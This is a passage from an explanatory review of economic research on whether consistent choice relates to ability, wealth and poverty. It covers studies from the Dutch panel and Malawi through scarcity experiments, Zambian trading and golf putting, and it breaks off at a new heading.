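Stango and Zinman then used factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, to reduce their 29 measures to eight factors. The cognitive skills were in the first factor, with overconfidence and mistakes in everyday mathematics. Inconsistent choice was in the second, which combines two scores for violating GARP along with narrow bracketing and limited memory. Narrow bracketing means judging each gamble separately, which can lead someone to choose a dominated combination.

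This is the best evidence that inconsistency is more than just low intelligence, but it is limited. Two of the scores in the second factor would tend to correlate anyway because they test the same axiom. Memory is also a mental ability, so the factor does not cleanly separate how people choose from how well their minds work.

People's scores on the factors were related to their financial decisions, financial condition and well-being even after controls. Those results concern the factors as a whole, so they don't show what GARP violations contribute by themselves. Participants earned a flat $10 for each part of the survey, regardless of their choices in the GARP task. Someone who clicks through surveys carelessly might do so in both rounds, and repeating the measurement does not remove such errors.

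### A decision skill that predicts earnings

In *Economic Decision-Making Skill Predicts Income in Two Countries*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) used better controls for intelligence but measured a different skill. In their "Assignment Game", participants act as managers and give each of three or four fictional workers a different task, trying to maximize the team's average output. They see each worker's output on several days, with each day shown for two seconds, and then a short review.

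Doing well requires understanding comparative advantage. Suppose worker 1 produces 10 units at task A or 8 at task B, and worker 2 produces 9 at A or 3 at B. Giving worker 1 their best task leaves worker 2 with task B, for a total of 13. Swapping the tasks gives 17, even though worker 1 then does their weaker task.

The researchers tested 1,008 full-time workers in the United States and 2,297 employed people in Denmark. People who scored one standard deviation higher earned 8 percent more in the United States and 6 percent in Denmark. The differences were 10 and 7 percent in jobs that involve many decisions, but the score was unrelated to earnings in jobs that involve few.

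Only the American result shows that the skill predicts earnings beyond IQ. The Americans also took Raven's matrices, a numeracy test and the same kind of reasoning puzzles as the Dutch panel, and the game predicted earnings almost twice as strongly as Raven's. The Danes took a shorter version of the game and no other cognitive tests. Even in the American data, some of the 8 percent could reflect intelligence that the tests did not measure, since the game also relies on working memory and its scores correlated at 0.38 with Raven's.

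A person can choose consistently and still score poorly in this game. The correct answer is the assignment with the highest output, whereas a consistency score doesn't depend on what a person is trying to achieve. Caplin and colleagues found that many participants gave worker 1 the best task for that worker, then worker 2 the best one left, and so on. Someone who always does this is following a stable rule, but in the example above they get 13 units instead of 17. The game also doesn't test whether a person's choices conflict with each other. The results are therefore evidence that skilled decision-making pays, but they don't show whether consistency does.

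### Consistent people who decide badly

Researchers who treat the CCEI as a measure of ability assume that consistent people generally decide well, although a person with a ruinous habit can still earn a perfect score. In the presentation *Decisionmaking Quality*, Silverman (2015), one of the researchers behind the Dutch study, summarizes the argument for the score as "quality ⇒ rationality", meaning that good choices must be consistent. It doesn't follow that consistent choices are good. Nitsch and colleagues call the use of consistency indices to compare people "ad hoc".

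Caliari (2023), in *Rationality is not consistency*, argues that earlier evidence for a link between consistency and ability often confuses two kinds of axiom. Consistency axioms restrict only how a person's choices fit together, while preference axioms restrict what the person may want. The rule against dominated choices is an example of the second kind, since it requires people to want more money. Budget-line experiments mix the two, because GARP also assumes that people want more.

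Caliari's own experiment isolated consistency by using the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone violates the basic form of this axiom by picking x when y is available and picking y on another occasion when x is available. Caliari found no evidence that following such axioms indicates decision-making ability, but suggestive evidence that following some preference axioms does. The published successor, *On the relation between rationality and consistency* (Caliari, 2026), reports that less sophisticated people often used simple rules, which made them consistent, while more sophisticated people sometimes randomized on purpose and so appeared inconsistent.

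The Dutch results only partly fit this objection. Penalizing dominated choices widened the education gap, as expected if that part of the score reflects ability, but it added almost nothing to the prediction of wealth. Caliari's results therefore don't explain away the link between consistency and wealth, but they make it harder to assume that the link exists because consistent people are more able.

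### Paying school fees in Malawi

Random assignment avoids the problem of noisy controls because it makes groups alike on average in intelligence and everything else. In 2012, researchers in Malawi randomly chose classes at 33 secondary schools and gave the girls in them a year of school fees and a small cash allowance, together worth about 70 dollars per student. Four years later, they tested the girls with tasks much like the Dutch one. Kim, Choi, Kim and Pop-Eleches published the results in *Science* in 2018.

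The support helped girls who had been in 9th grade, the first year for which Malawian families must pay. They were 8.3 percentage points less likely to drop out and 14.1 points more likely to pass a national exam, according to *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. Their rationality scores were also 3.3 points higher for choices about risk and 3.1 points higher for choices between earlier and later payments. Girls who had been in 10th grade showed no gain in schooling or decision-making.

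This pattern suggests that schooling made the younger girls more consistent. The cash had stopped years before the test, so it is unlikely to have affected their choices directly. However, the researchers randomized only 83 classrooms in these two grades, so the results are less certain than a sample of 2,812 girls would suggest, especially when each grade is analyzed separately.

The researchers also tested whether the programme had made the girls more consistent by changing their preferences, cognitive abilities or personality. Together, these explained only about a third of the improvement. Noisy measures are a problem here too. If the cognitive test missed part of what the girls had learned, the true share is higher, and much of the improvement could be a by-product of better reasoning.

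### An extra year of school in Britain

Britain raised its minimum school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972. The change applied to children born after 1 September 1957, so researchers can compare people born just before and just after that date, who should otherwise be very similar. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* uses this design with brain scans.

In *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019) asked 2,700 people born within three years of the cutoff to make 25 choices about risk with real money. The reform had affected their education, qualifications and income, but the researchers found no effect on the quality of their decisions.

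The British result may not contradict the one from Malawi, because the reform was a weak test. Only about a quarter of children had been leaving school at 15, according to IZA World of Labor's *How effective is compulsory schooling as a policy instrument?*, so only they got an extra year. If it raised their scores by 3.3 points, as in Malawi, the average for everyone born after the cutoff would rise by only about 0.8 points. If scores vary as much as in the Dutch panel, even a plain comparison of the two halves of the sample would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points, and a method that also allows for age differences would have a wider one. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed one the size of Malawi's.

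Gray, Montagnoli and Moro (2017) similarly found little sign that the British school-leaving reforms of 1947 and 1972 changed financial behaviour, except that women affected by the earlier reform had better saving habits. Banks and colleagues report that the 1972 reform affected income, but an article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that England's extensions of schooling produced little or no gain. If Banks and colleagues are right, schooling can change people's incomes without a detectable change in how consistently they choose.

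### Raising consistency with a drug

A drug can change people's mental state for a few hours without changing their education. In *Improving Rationality by Increasing Attention*, Chung, Doren and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 healthy volunteers in Zurich to a placebo or one of three drugs that act on attention. Neither the volunteers nor the staff knew who had received what. The volunteers then made 20 choices between gambles in a task taken from the Malawi study.

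| Group (40 people each) | Dominated choices | People who made none |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 3.4% | 25 |
| Nicotine | 2.8% | 29 |
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | 2.1% | 30 |
| Reboxetine | 1.9% | 34 |

Reboxetine, which increases the effect of the brain chemical noradrenaline, had the clearest results. People who took it made fewer dominated choices and had fewer preference cycles. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the better gambles sooner and for longer. The difference of 1.5 percentage points in dominated choices is close to the 1.8 points that Chung and colleagues cite for the 9th graders in Malawi.

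The size of the drug's effect is uncertain. Reboxetine also raises cortisol, a stress hormone that may make choices less consistent, so the researchers held cortisol constant in the main analysis to isolate the effect of attention. This adjustment more than doubles the estimated effect, to 3.3 points, which would eliminate nearly all the dominated choices in the placebo group. The raw difference is a better guide to what a person taking the drug would experience. One of the six measures of rationality, the swaps index, moved slightly in the opposite direction, though not significantly. The researchers registered the trial in advance, but without a complete list of measures.

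### From consistency to better outcomes

The Malawi and Zurich experiments are evidence that schooling and attention can change consistency, but they don't show that such a change affects people's lives. The Zurich volunteers went home after about five hours, and Chung and colleagues did not measure any outcomes outside the laboratory. No known study has shown that making people more consistent makes them richer, healthier or less indebted.

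Following the Malawian girls for longer would not show whether consistency itself improves people's finances. If those who received support later earned more, the cause could be their exam results, their reading and arithmetic, or the people they met at school. To isolate the effect of consistency, researchers would need a treatment that changes how consistently people choose and affects their finances in no other way.

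Such an experiment would also have to be very large if the outcome were wealth. If the Dutch link is entirely causal and a treatment raises the CCEI by 0.033, about as much as the Malawi programme seems to have done, wealth would rise by about 4.6 percent. Because wealth varies so much between households, the experiment would need roughly 20,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

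A smaller experiment could measure mistakes that are more directly connected to how people choose. Many people correct their conflicting choices when someone points them out, so researchers could offer randomly selected bank customers practice at spotting such conflicts, then check customers' records for payments towards the wrong credit card or fees for declined purchases. The practice would have to exclude advice about cards or fees, since customers might otherwise save money just by following it.

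## Whether poverty makes choices less consistent

People may also choose inconsistently because they are poor. Someone wondering how to pay the rent has less attention left for comparing prices or reading a contract. If this leads to bad choices that keep the person poor, a low consistency score is partly a result of poverty. Haushofer and Fehr (2014) propose such a loop, in which poverty causes stress and low mood, which lead to short-sighted and overcautious decisions that make poverty harder to escape.

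A shortage of money could make it harder for people to concentrate, make their choices conflict with each other more often, or make them suffer more from each mistake even if they make no more mistakes than anyone else. Discussions of poverty often merge these claims, although evidence for one is little help in judging the others.

### Reasoning tests in a mall and in sugar-cane villages

Most research on this question tests scarcity theory, which the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir developed. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* divides the theory into two proposals: that money worries use up mental capacity (a "bandwidth tax"), and that people concentrate on the resource they lack and neglect other things ("tunneling").

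Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, tested the bandwidth tax on shoppers at a New Jersey mall. In the first experiment, 101 shoppers thought about how they would deal with imagined financial problems, such as a car repair. The repair cost 150 dollars for half of them and 1,500 dollars for the other half. While thinking about these problems, they took a Raven's matrices test and a test of cognitive control, the ability to suppress a first impulse.

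With the cheap repair, shoppers above and below the median income did about equally well on the tests. With the expensive one, the poorer half did much worse, but the richer half did not. This difference persisted when people earned 25 cents for each correct answer, and when they finished dealing with the repair before taking the tests. It disappeared when the same numbers appeared in problems unrelated to money. The effects were very large, around 0.9 standard deviations, which Mani and colleagues translate into about 13 IQ points.

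Researchers followed 464 sugar-cane farmers in India, who receive most of their income once a year. Before the harvest, 78 percent had recently pawned belongings, compared with 4 percent afterwards. The farmers solved an average of 4.35 of 10 Raven's puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 after it. On a test of cognitive control that asks how many digits are on the screen (the answer to "5 5 5" is three), they took an average of 146 seconds before the harvest and 132 after.

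The farmers took the tests twice, so practice could explain the improvement. Mani and colleagues therefore tested 100 farmers only after the harvest. These farmers did about as well on the puzzles as those who had practised, and were about as fast on the digits, though there was some sign that practice reduced errors. Hard work and worry about the crop don't seem to explain the result either, because it was similar for 316 farmers who had finished harvesting but were still waiting for their money.

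The mall experiments are more doubtful. In a comment in *Science*, Wicherts and Scholten objected that splitting people into rich and poor at the median income discards information, and that the tests were so easy that many people got nearly everything right. The difference between rich and poor no longer held up when they reanalysed the experiments using each person's actual income. According to Collins's online teaching notes, *Scarcity*, Mani and colleagues replied with an analysis that pooled the experiments.

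Even if all of these results are right, they come from reasoning tests, and neither study measured whether people's choices were consistent with each other. Reasoning is only loosely related to consistency, so lower scores on these tests don't establish that choices became less consistent.

### Before and after payday

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, tested consistency directly. They recruited 3,821 Americans with household incomes of up to $40,000 for two online studies and randomly assigned them to take a survey shortly before or after payday. The two groups should therefore have been alike in intelligence, schooling and everything else except how much money they had that week.

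The second study was larger, and it was better controlled because about 98 percent of the group assigned to answer before payday did so. That group's median balance in checking and savings accounts was $1,000, compared with $1,500 in the other group, and its median spending in the past week was $400, compared with $600.

In this study, 1,119 people did the same task as the Dutch panel, with 25 choices between two accounts.

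| Measure | After payday | Difference before payday | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.009 |
| CCEI that also penalizes dominated choices | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.013 |
| Saved at least as much when the interest rate rose (first study) | 84% | −2 points | 1.3 points |
| Switched at most once in a list of choices about effort (first study) | 89% | −2 points | 1.8 points |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The CCEI result is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.02. In the Dutch panel, the gap between high- and low-income households was 0.045, or 0.033 after adjusting for other traits, so a week of being short of money can't account for it. Carvalho and colleagues also found no difference in susceptibility to framing, which they tested with a version of the disease problem.

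In a footnote, they report that people with a higher CCEI had more assets in this sample too. The link between consistency and wealth therefore doesn't rest on the Dutch panel alone, although the footnote doesn't give its size.

The cognitive tests showed no effect either. The second study used the same digit-counting task as in India, and the two groups' response times differed by 0.004 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.05 either way. Carvalho and colleagues calculate that the corresponding difference among the Indian farmers was 1.12 standard deviations. The farmers' shortage doesn't seem to have been many times deeper, since in a pilot for the Indian study, total spending was only 10 percent lower before the harvest, and spending excluding food and events such as weddings was 30 percent lower. But it probably lasted much longer than a week.

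One weakness of the second study is that the typical person assigned to answer before payday answered about six days ahead, not on the last day, when money would have been tightest. People in that group reported more money worries, but the difference was modest and statistically significant on two of five questions. The results were similar among people who had to cut back on food before payday or could not easily raise $2,000 in an emergency. In *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, Mani and colleagues still argue that mental load rises as payday approaches and link it to several known behaviours.

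Payday did affect choices about time. In the first study, people divided 500 dollars between an earlier and a later cheque. Those waiting for payday put more into the earlier cheque when it came today than when it came in four weeks, an increase of 10.60 dollars relative to those already paid. Payday made no difference when people chose between doing a short survey soon and a longer one later, so Carvalho and colleagues conclude that those waiting for payday probably needed the cash and did not have weaker self-control. A preference for money today can also be part of a stable ranking, so it is not in itself an inconsistency.

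### Trading soap for salt in Zambia

Poverty could make some choices more consistent, because people have more reason to think about a decision when more depends on it. In *Poor and Rational*, Fehr, Fink and Jack (2022) found that poverty was associated with more consistent choices among small farmers in Zambia, who made 5,842 decisions about whether to trade one household item for another.

The farmers received an item as thanks for answering a survey. The researchers chose at random whether a farmer got, for example, a packet of washing powder or a packet of salt. Each was worth about 50 US cents, a fifth of a day's wage. At the end of the interview, the farmer could swap the item they had received for the other one at no cost.

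About half of the farmers should trade, whichever item is more popular. Suppose 60 out of 100 prefer washing powder and 50 get each item. Of the 50 with washing powder, 20 would rather have salt, and of the 50 with salt, 30 would rather have washing powder, so 50 people should trade. If fewer do, some must be holding on to an item only because they already have it, which economists call the endowment effect.

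Only 35 percent of the farmers traded the item they were given for the other one. Farmers with a fixed favourite would get the wrong item half the time, so if 70 percent had a favourite, they would account for all the trades. This implies that at least 30 percent would have kept either item. As far as the researchers could tell, the low rate wasn't due to politeness or confusion about the procedure. The 2020 draft of the study reports that the rate hardly changed when they drew lots in front of the farmers, shortened the wait or asked for the swap as a favour.

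Farmers traded more when they were poorer, according to three comparisons in the draft:

- In the hungry season before the harvest, they were 7 to 12 percentage points more likely to trade than just after a harvest.
- Those who had received a loan of food or cash two to three weeks earlier were about 18 points less likely to trade than those in villages without loans.
- The poorest fifth were about 5 points more likely to trade than the richest fifth, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

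The trading rate was about 30 percent after the 2014 harvest. A rise of 10 points from there means that the minimum share of people who would keep whichever item they were given fell from 40 to 20 percent. The loan result is less certain because the estimate is imprecise and the effect disappeared within weeks. Loans were also assigned to villages at random, but their exact timing was not random.

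Fehr and colleagues attribute the pattern to the stakes. A packet of salt matters more to a family that is running out of food, so the family has more reason to think about the swap. To test this, they offered some farmers a choice between a solar lamp and its cash value, $14, when food was plentiful. The trading rate was about 10 percentage points higher than for the cheap items and not significantly below the rate expected with no endowment effect.

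Mental capacity doesn't seem to have played a part. The farmers did no worse on reasoning and attention tests in the hungry season, and their scores didn't explain who traded. Fehr and colleagues suggest that practice could have inflated the improvement among the Indian farmers, since the Indian study could not follow the same people over several seasons. The 100 late entrants in India at least partly address this concern.

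In the Zambian task, real choices depended less on an irrelevant detail during a shortage, which is the opposite of what the poverty loop predicts. However, the task doesn't measure violations of GARP, and keeping a packet of salt you didn't ask for is not a serious error. The Danish shoppers who worried about money also had slightly higher efficiency scores, though that evidence is much weaker.

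### Beer on the beach

Americans with lower incomes may also be less swayed by context when they judge what something is worth. In *Scarcity Frames Value*, Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan (2015) asked people how much they would pay for a beer to drink on the beach, bought from either a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery store. In another question, people could save 50 dollars on a tablet by travelling to a shop half an hour away. More people usually make the trip when the tablet costs 300 dollars than when it costs 1,000, although the saving is the same.

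A third question concerned a gamble with a 7 in 36 chance of winning 9 dollars. Some people rated this gamble, and others rated a version that also had a 29 in 36 chance of losing 5 cents. The possible loss makes the second version strictly worse, yet people tend to rate it higher, perhaps because 9 dollars looks good next to 5 cents.

The table shows how much the irrelevant detail changed the average answer. In each experiment, the researchers split participants into two groups at the median income, adjusted for household size.

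| Question | People | Higher income | Lower income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, small online sample | 149 | $1.88 | −$0.93 |
| Beer, larger online sample | 578 | $1.40 | $0.33 |
| Beer, representative US sample | 1,898 | $1.34 | $0.50 |
| Tablet, online sample | 702 | 28 points | 11 points |
| Tablet, representative US sample | 1,893 | 20 points | 15 points |
| Gamble, rated from 1 to 20 | 503 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

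Poorer people were less affected in every row, but the difference shrank as the samples improved. For the beer, it fell from $2.81 in the smallest sample to $0.84 in the representative one.

Shah and colleagues argue that people who are short of money judge a price by what else they would have to give up, which is the same wherever the beer comes from. When asked what they were thinking about, lower-income participants were more likely to mention such trade-offs. The explanation applies only to questions about what something is worth. Income made no difference in three other tests, including one in which an arbitrary number influences what people will pay, so poorer participants were not more careful in general.

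Each participant saw only one version of a question, so the experiments compare groups and can't identify who would have contradicted themselves. The questions were also hypothetical, and "lower income" meant the lower half of an ordinary sample, not people in severe hardship.

### What has replicated

In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies from the literature on scarcity. Many of the originals had tried to make people feel poor for a few minutes, then measured outcomes ranging from materialism to sensitivity to pain. Only 4 of the 20 replications gave a significant result and 6 effects went in the opposite direction, according to Collins in *Replicating scarcity*, even though the new samples were about 2.5 times as large as the originals. O'Donnell and colleagues decline to treat this as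 a success rate for the whole field because the studies differ so much.

Some findings about money did hold up. FORRT's *Effects of Perceived Scarcity on Financial Decision Making*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a successful replication of an experiment on how feeling poor affects borrowing. Collins thinks feeling poor may well influence financial decisions, but that people should stop repeating the story of a car repair lowering a poor person's IQ by 13 points.

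The evidence for the context effects is mixed. In most of their experiments, Shah and colleagues compared people who already differed in income or, in one case, in dieting. They created the scarcity themselves in only one experiment, by giving some of the 74 participants much less time to play a trivia game. According to FORRT's *Scarcity Frames Value* entry, O'Donnell and colleagues repeated that experiment with roughly 200 people and found no significant effect (p = 0.19). The entry also lists one successful replication, from a set of student projects published in 2023.

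The income comparison has replicated better. Isler, Yilmaz and Dulleck (2023) repeated the beer and computer questions with 3,442 people during the COVID-19 pandemic in a preregistered study, *Scarcity improves economic valuations when cognitively salient*. The context effects again tended to be smaller among people with low incomes, especially those with money worries on their minds. This is good evidence that poorer people answer these questions more consistently, but weaker evidence that scarcity is the reason, because people with low incomes differ from others in many ways and the experiment that randomly assigned scarcity did not replicate.

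### Attention at work and stress in the laboratory

Being short of cash may still affect how well people work. In *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?* (2025), Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues varied when low-paid Indian workers received wages they had already earned. The workers were paid by the piece, so the timing didn't change their incentive to work hard. Those who got cash early used it to pay off debts and buy essentials, then produced about 7 percent more and made fewer costly mistakes. The gains were concentrated among the poorer workers.

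This experiment is probably the best evidence that money worries use up attention, because it comes from real work instead of a puzzle. The explanation is less certain than the effect. Fehr and colleagues, describing a 2019 draft, call the evidence for reduced attention "suggestive". The experiment also isn't much evidence about consistency, since a careless error on a production line doesn't reveal a preference.

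If poverty harms choices through stress, stress alone should lower consistency. Cettolin, Dalton and colleagues tested this in *Cortisol Meets GARP* (2020) by having volunteers hold a hand in ice-cold water, which raises the stress hormone cortisol, before they made budget choices. Their choices were no less consistent than those of a comparison group, either straight afterwards or 20 minutes later, when cortisol peaks. This casts some doubt on adjusting for cortisol in the Zurich drug trial. However, a few minutes of cold water doesn't reproduce the stress of years of debt, and it doesn't give people anything to keep worrying about.

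### When the same mistake costs more

Poor people can lose more from inconsistency without being any more inconsistent. Before turning to their own explanation, Mani and colleagues mention that poverty may leave "less room for error", so that the same mistake has worse results.

A rough calculation with the payday figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose a person's well-being rises with the logarithm of weekly spending, so that each extra dollar matters less the more they spend. A mistake that wastes 100 dollars costs someone who would have spent 600

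ln(600) − ln(500) = 0.18,

and someone who would have spent 400

ln(400) − ln(300) = 0.29.

The second person loses almost 60 percent more well-being from the same mistake, so they would have to make about 37 percent fewer mistakes like it to lose no more than the first person. A farmer in the hungry season could therefore choose more carefully than after the harvest and still suffer more from bad choices.

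A consistency score does not capture this, because it measures violations as a share of the budget. It also leaves out the later consequences of a mistake. Anyone who forgets a bill may owe a late fee, but a person without savings may also have to borrow at a high rate to pay the bill and the fee. In the Icelandic data, low scorers took many more payday loans than high scorers only among people who had little money available, which fits this account.

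Low scores and hardship can therefore be linked even if poverty has no effect on how people choose. For the same reason, giving people money, or a cheaper way to borrow, might prevent much of the damage without making their choices more consistent.

### A bad week and a poor life

All of these experiments studied short-term changes in how much money people had. The Americans waiting for payday knew when their money would come, and the farmers waiting for a harvest knew roughly when theirs would. Lifelong poverty can involve worse schools, poorer health, unpredictable income and childhood hardship. Mani and colleagues say they tested an immediate effect, and they leave open whether it contributes to long-term harm. Carvalho and colleagues also leave open whether their results apply to a lasting change in income.

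In the payday experiment, the median balance differed by 500 dollars. In the Dutch panel, households' wealth differed by up to hundreds of thousands of euros, and many had probably been richer or poorer than their neighbours for decades. The payday experiment makes it unlikely that the poorer Dutch participants scored low because they were short of cash that week, but it can't rule out that years of poverty had made them less consistent.

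In the Zambian cognitive tests, wealthier farmers scored clearly higher than poorer ones, but neither a hungry season nor a loan consistently changed scores. Long-term poverty may have harmed the poorer farmers' reasoning, or people who reason well may have accumulated more wealth. These two explanations can't be distinguished by comparing seasons.

Evidence from one-off cash payments is also inconclusive. In *How Effective Is (More) Money?* (2022), Jaroszewicz and colleagues randomly gave Americans in poverty 500 dollars, 2,000 dollars or nothing. The larger sum was about two months' income for the typical household. Surveys over the next 15 weeks found no improvement in finances, well-being or cognitive capacity. This counts against the idea that a modest sum quickly frees up mental capacity, but recipients soon spent the money, and the researchers didn't measure whether people's choices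 were consistent. Researchers measured consistency in the Malawian programme, but its payments were tied to schooling.

A better test would add the 25 budget choices to a trial that pays people a regular income for several years. If scores vary as much as they do in the Dutch panel, about 290 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.033, the adjusted gap between high- and low-income Dutch households.

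## People who do well despite inconsistent choices

Nearly everyone who makes enough choices violates GARP, so many successful people must be inconsistent. Some researchers conclude that consistency matters little for how well people live. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched for evidence that people lose anything by breaking rules such as transitivity, and found very little.

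### A search for the costs

Arkes and colleagues first looked for money pumps, in which someone repeatedly exploits a person's cyclical choices among three or more options. They found no case in 107 articles.

They then looked at preference reversals, in which people rank two options differently depending on how someone asks. Suppose lottery ticket A offers a good chance of a small prize and ticket B a small chance of a large one. A person picks A over B, but would sell A for 3 dollars and wants 5 dollars for B. A trader can sell them B for 5 dollars, trade them A for it, and then buy A back for 3 dollars. The person now has no ticket and is 2 dollars poorer.

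Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether they cost people anything. In those experiments, researchers used trades like these to exploit participants' reversals. In one, the share of choices that were reversals fell from 33 percent to below 5 percent after nine rounds. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades, and in a third, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped within three rounds. In the fourth, reversals were rare from the start and did not become rarer, but the average loss from each one fell by 39 percent. Reversals can cost money when someone exploits them, but these participants quickly learned to protect themselves.

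The only evidence that framing effects harmed people came from a few negotiation studies, some of which counted towards students' course grades. On 26 October 2011, a member of Arkes's three-person team also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people "less rich, less healthy" or less accurate in their beliefs. The replies named ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. They set aside the 2005 Pittsburgh study by Parker and Fischhoff because it did not link incoherence to worse outcomes in the same area of life.

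Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of harm from inconsistent choices doesn't show that there is none. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or found none and been unable to publish the result.

Much of the relevant evidence appeared after they sent out their question. The Dutch wealth result appeared in a journal in 2014, the detailed Pittsburgh results on evictions and other outcomes in 2015, the American study of dominated health plans in 2017, and the Icelandic payday loan study in 2024. Researchers have now looked for harm from inconsistent choices, and people with low scores do tend to be worse off.

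Arkes and colleagues could reply that these studies don't meet their standard either. The Dutch and Icelandic studies, like the Pittsburgh study, compare scores from an experiment with outcomes outside it. A dominated health plan directly costs its buyer money, but Arkes and colleagues don't list dominance among their rules of coherence. Their narrower findings have held up better, since none of these later studies documents a real money pump or measures how much framing alone harms people.

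The claim that people learn to avoid costly violations looks weaker. In the trading experiments, people lost money at once and could see why. But British cardholders who put too much of their repayments towards the wrong card did not improve over ten months, and most of the American employees did not switch to a cheaper health plan the next year.

### Inconsistent people who earned more

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010) report in *Inconsistency Pays?* that inconsistent people can even earn more. They gave 881 people in Canada 72 choices, 40 between an earlier and a later payment and 32 involving risk. In one set, people could take 65 dollars today or wait a year for between 68.25 and 195 dollars. They repeated these questions with both dates a day, a month or a year later. They classed 758 people as time-inconsistent because their willingness to wait changed when both dates moved.

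The researchers valued each of a participant's 72 choices at its expected payoff, discounted later payments at 5 percent a year, and added up the results. The average total, which is not what participants took home, was 4,574 dollars. Time-inconsistent people averaged 213 dollars more than consistent ones, and people who violated expected utility theory averaged 112 dollars more than those who didn't.

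By this measure, waiting nearly always earns more. On the 20 choices with a one-year wait, someone who always took the 65 dollars would earn 1,283 dollars, and someone who always waited would earn 2,139. Both are time-consistent. Someone who takes the 65 dollars when it is available today, but waits when both dates are pushed back a year, is time-inconsistent but still earns more than the person who never waits. Berg and colleagues explain that the consistent people in their sample earned less because most of them were consistently impatient or consistently cautious.

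Avoiding risk also lowers the total. In one question, people chose between a sure 60 dollars and an even chance of 120 dollars or nothing; in another, the gamble was an even chance of 80 or 40 dollars. Of the 419 people who answered both questions the same way, 359 took the sure sum both times. Both gambles were worth 60 dollars on average, so refusing them cost nothing. Elsewhere the gamble was sometimes worth more than the sure sum, and a person who always avoids risk gives up the difference.

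Extra risk accounts for only part of the advantage of people who violated expected utility theory. They gained 19 of their 112 extra dollars on the risky choices and the other 93 by waiting for later payments. After controlling for risk-taking, income and other background factors, the researchers still found an advantage of 47 dollars for these violators and 197 dollars for time-inconsistent people. But they did not control for patience, which largely determines the total.

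The result therefore reflects how the researchers counted earnings more than any benefit of inconsistency. A person who always picked the option with the highest expected value would be perfectly consistent, and nobody could have higher expected earnings. The Dutch wealth result is harder to explain this way, because controlling for risk-taking in the experiment left it almost unchanged.

Becoming less consistent can be an improvement. Berg and colleagues give the example of a person who spends every pay cheque on a party the day it arrives. If that person starts to save, they become time-inconsistent, but few people would call the change a mistake.

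### Coherent beliefs that were no more accurate

Beliefs can also be coherent and wrong. In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) interviewed 133 people, nearly all economists, about the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. They told each person that 5 percent of men in their 50s without symptoms test positive and that 2.5 percent have the disease. They asked how likely a man with a positive test is to have cancer, and how likely a man with cancer is to test positive.

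The laws of probability require the first answer to be half the second, because half as many men have cancer as test positive. Answers of 30 and 60 percent are coherent, and so are 10 and 20 percent, even though the published figures are 34 and 68. The researchers measured accuracy using two other guesses, a man's lifetime chances of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it.

Among the 125 people with both scores, the correlation between incoherence and inaccuracy was −0.04. The 24 people with perfectly coherent answers were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5 on the lifetime risks, compared with 2.5 for everyone else, though this difference could be due to chance. With a sample this size, the result makes a strong link unlikely but doesn't rule out a correlation of about 0.1 between coherence and accuracy.

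This result is unsurprising, because a man can notice that one number should be half another without knowing how many men die of prostate cancer. The study also tested beliefs rather than choices. The researchers found no sign that incoherence affected whether men took the test, which depended more on advice from doctors and relatives. Since experts disagreed about whether healthy men should take the test at all, whether a man took it doesn't clearly show whether he decided well.

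### Golfers who putt better for par

Professional golf is a test of whether a bias that hurts performance can persist among top competitors. Each hole has a par, the number of strokes a professional often needs to finish it. Finishing in one stroke fewer is a birdie. Tournament rankings depend on total strokes over 72 holes, so a successful putt saves a stroke whether it is for par or for birdie.

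*Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* (Pope and Schweitzer, 2011) analysed more than 2.5 million putts by 421 golfers, using laser measurements of where each ball started and stopped. The golfers made birdie putts about 2 percentage points less often than comparable par putts, and tended to hit them more softly. Pope and Schweitzer attribute this to loss aversion, which means caring more about avoiding a loss than about making an equal gain. A golfer who sees a score above par as a loss concentrates harder on the putt that would prevent it.

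Par putts are often second attempts, so the golfer has already seen how the ball rolls on that green. In *Loss Aversion and Learning in Professional Golf Putting*, Lee (2026) found that players on the 2020 Korean tour made 46 percent of par putts from ten feet but only 27 percent of birdie putts from that distance. They were also much more successful on second putts than on first putts from the same distance, so the 19-point gap overstates the effect of par. Pope and Schweitzer's smaller estimate is more reliable because they accounted for this learning and compared putts from within an inch of each other on the same hole.

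Elmore and Urbaczewski (2021), in *Loss Aversion in Professional Golf*, studied two US Open holes that the organisers changed from par 5 to par 4 without substantially altering them. Players took up to 0.19 fewer strokes on one hole and 0.22 fewer on the other when the holes were par 4, according to the University of Denver's *The Daniels Effect*. This is a framing effect outside the laboratory, although the tournaments compared were in different years, so the players or their equipment may also have changed.

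A golfer who plays all four rounds attempts about 45 birdie putts, so Pope and Schweitzer estimate that the bias adds slightly more than one stroke per tournament. They calculate that one stroke fewer in each tournament would have earned the top 20 golfers of 2007 an average of 640,000 dollars more that year, or 17.6 percent of their winnings. The actual gain might be smaller, because concentration may be limited, as Pope and Schweitzer note, and a golfer who concentrated harder on birdie putts might miss more par putts.

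### Fund managers who sell badly

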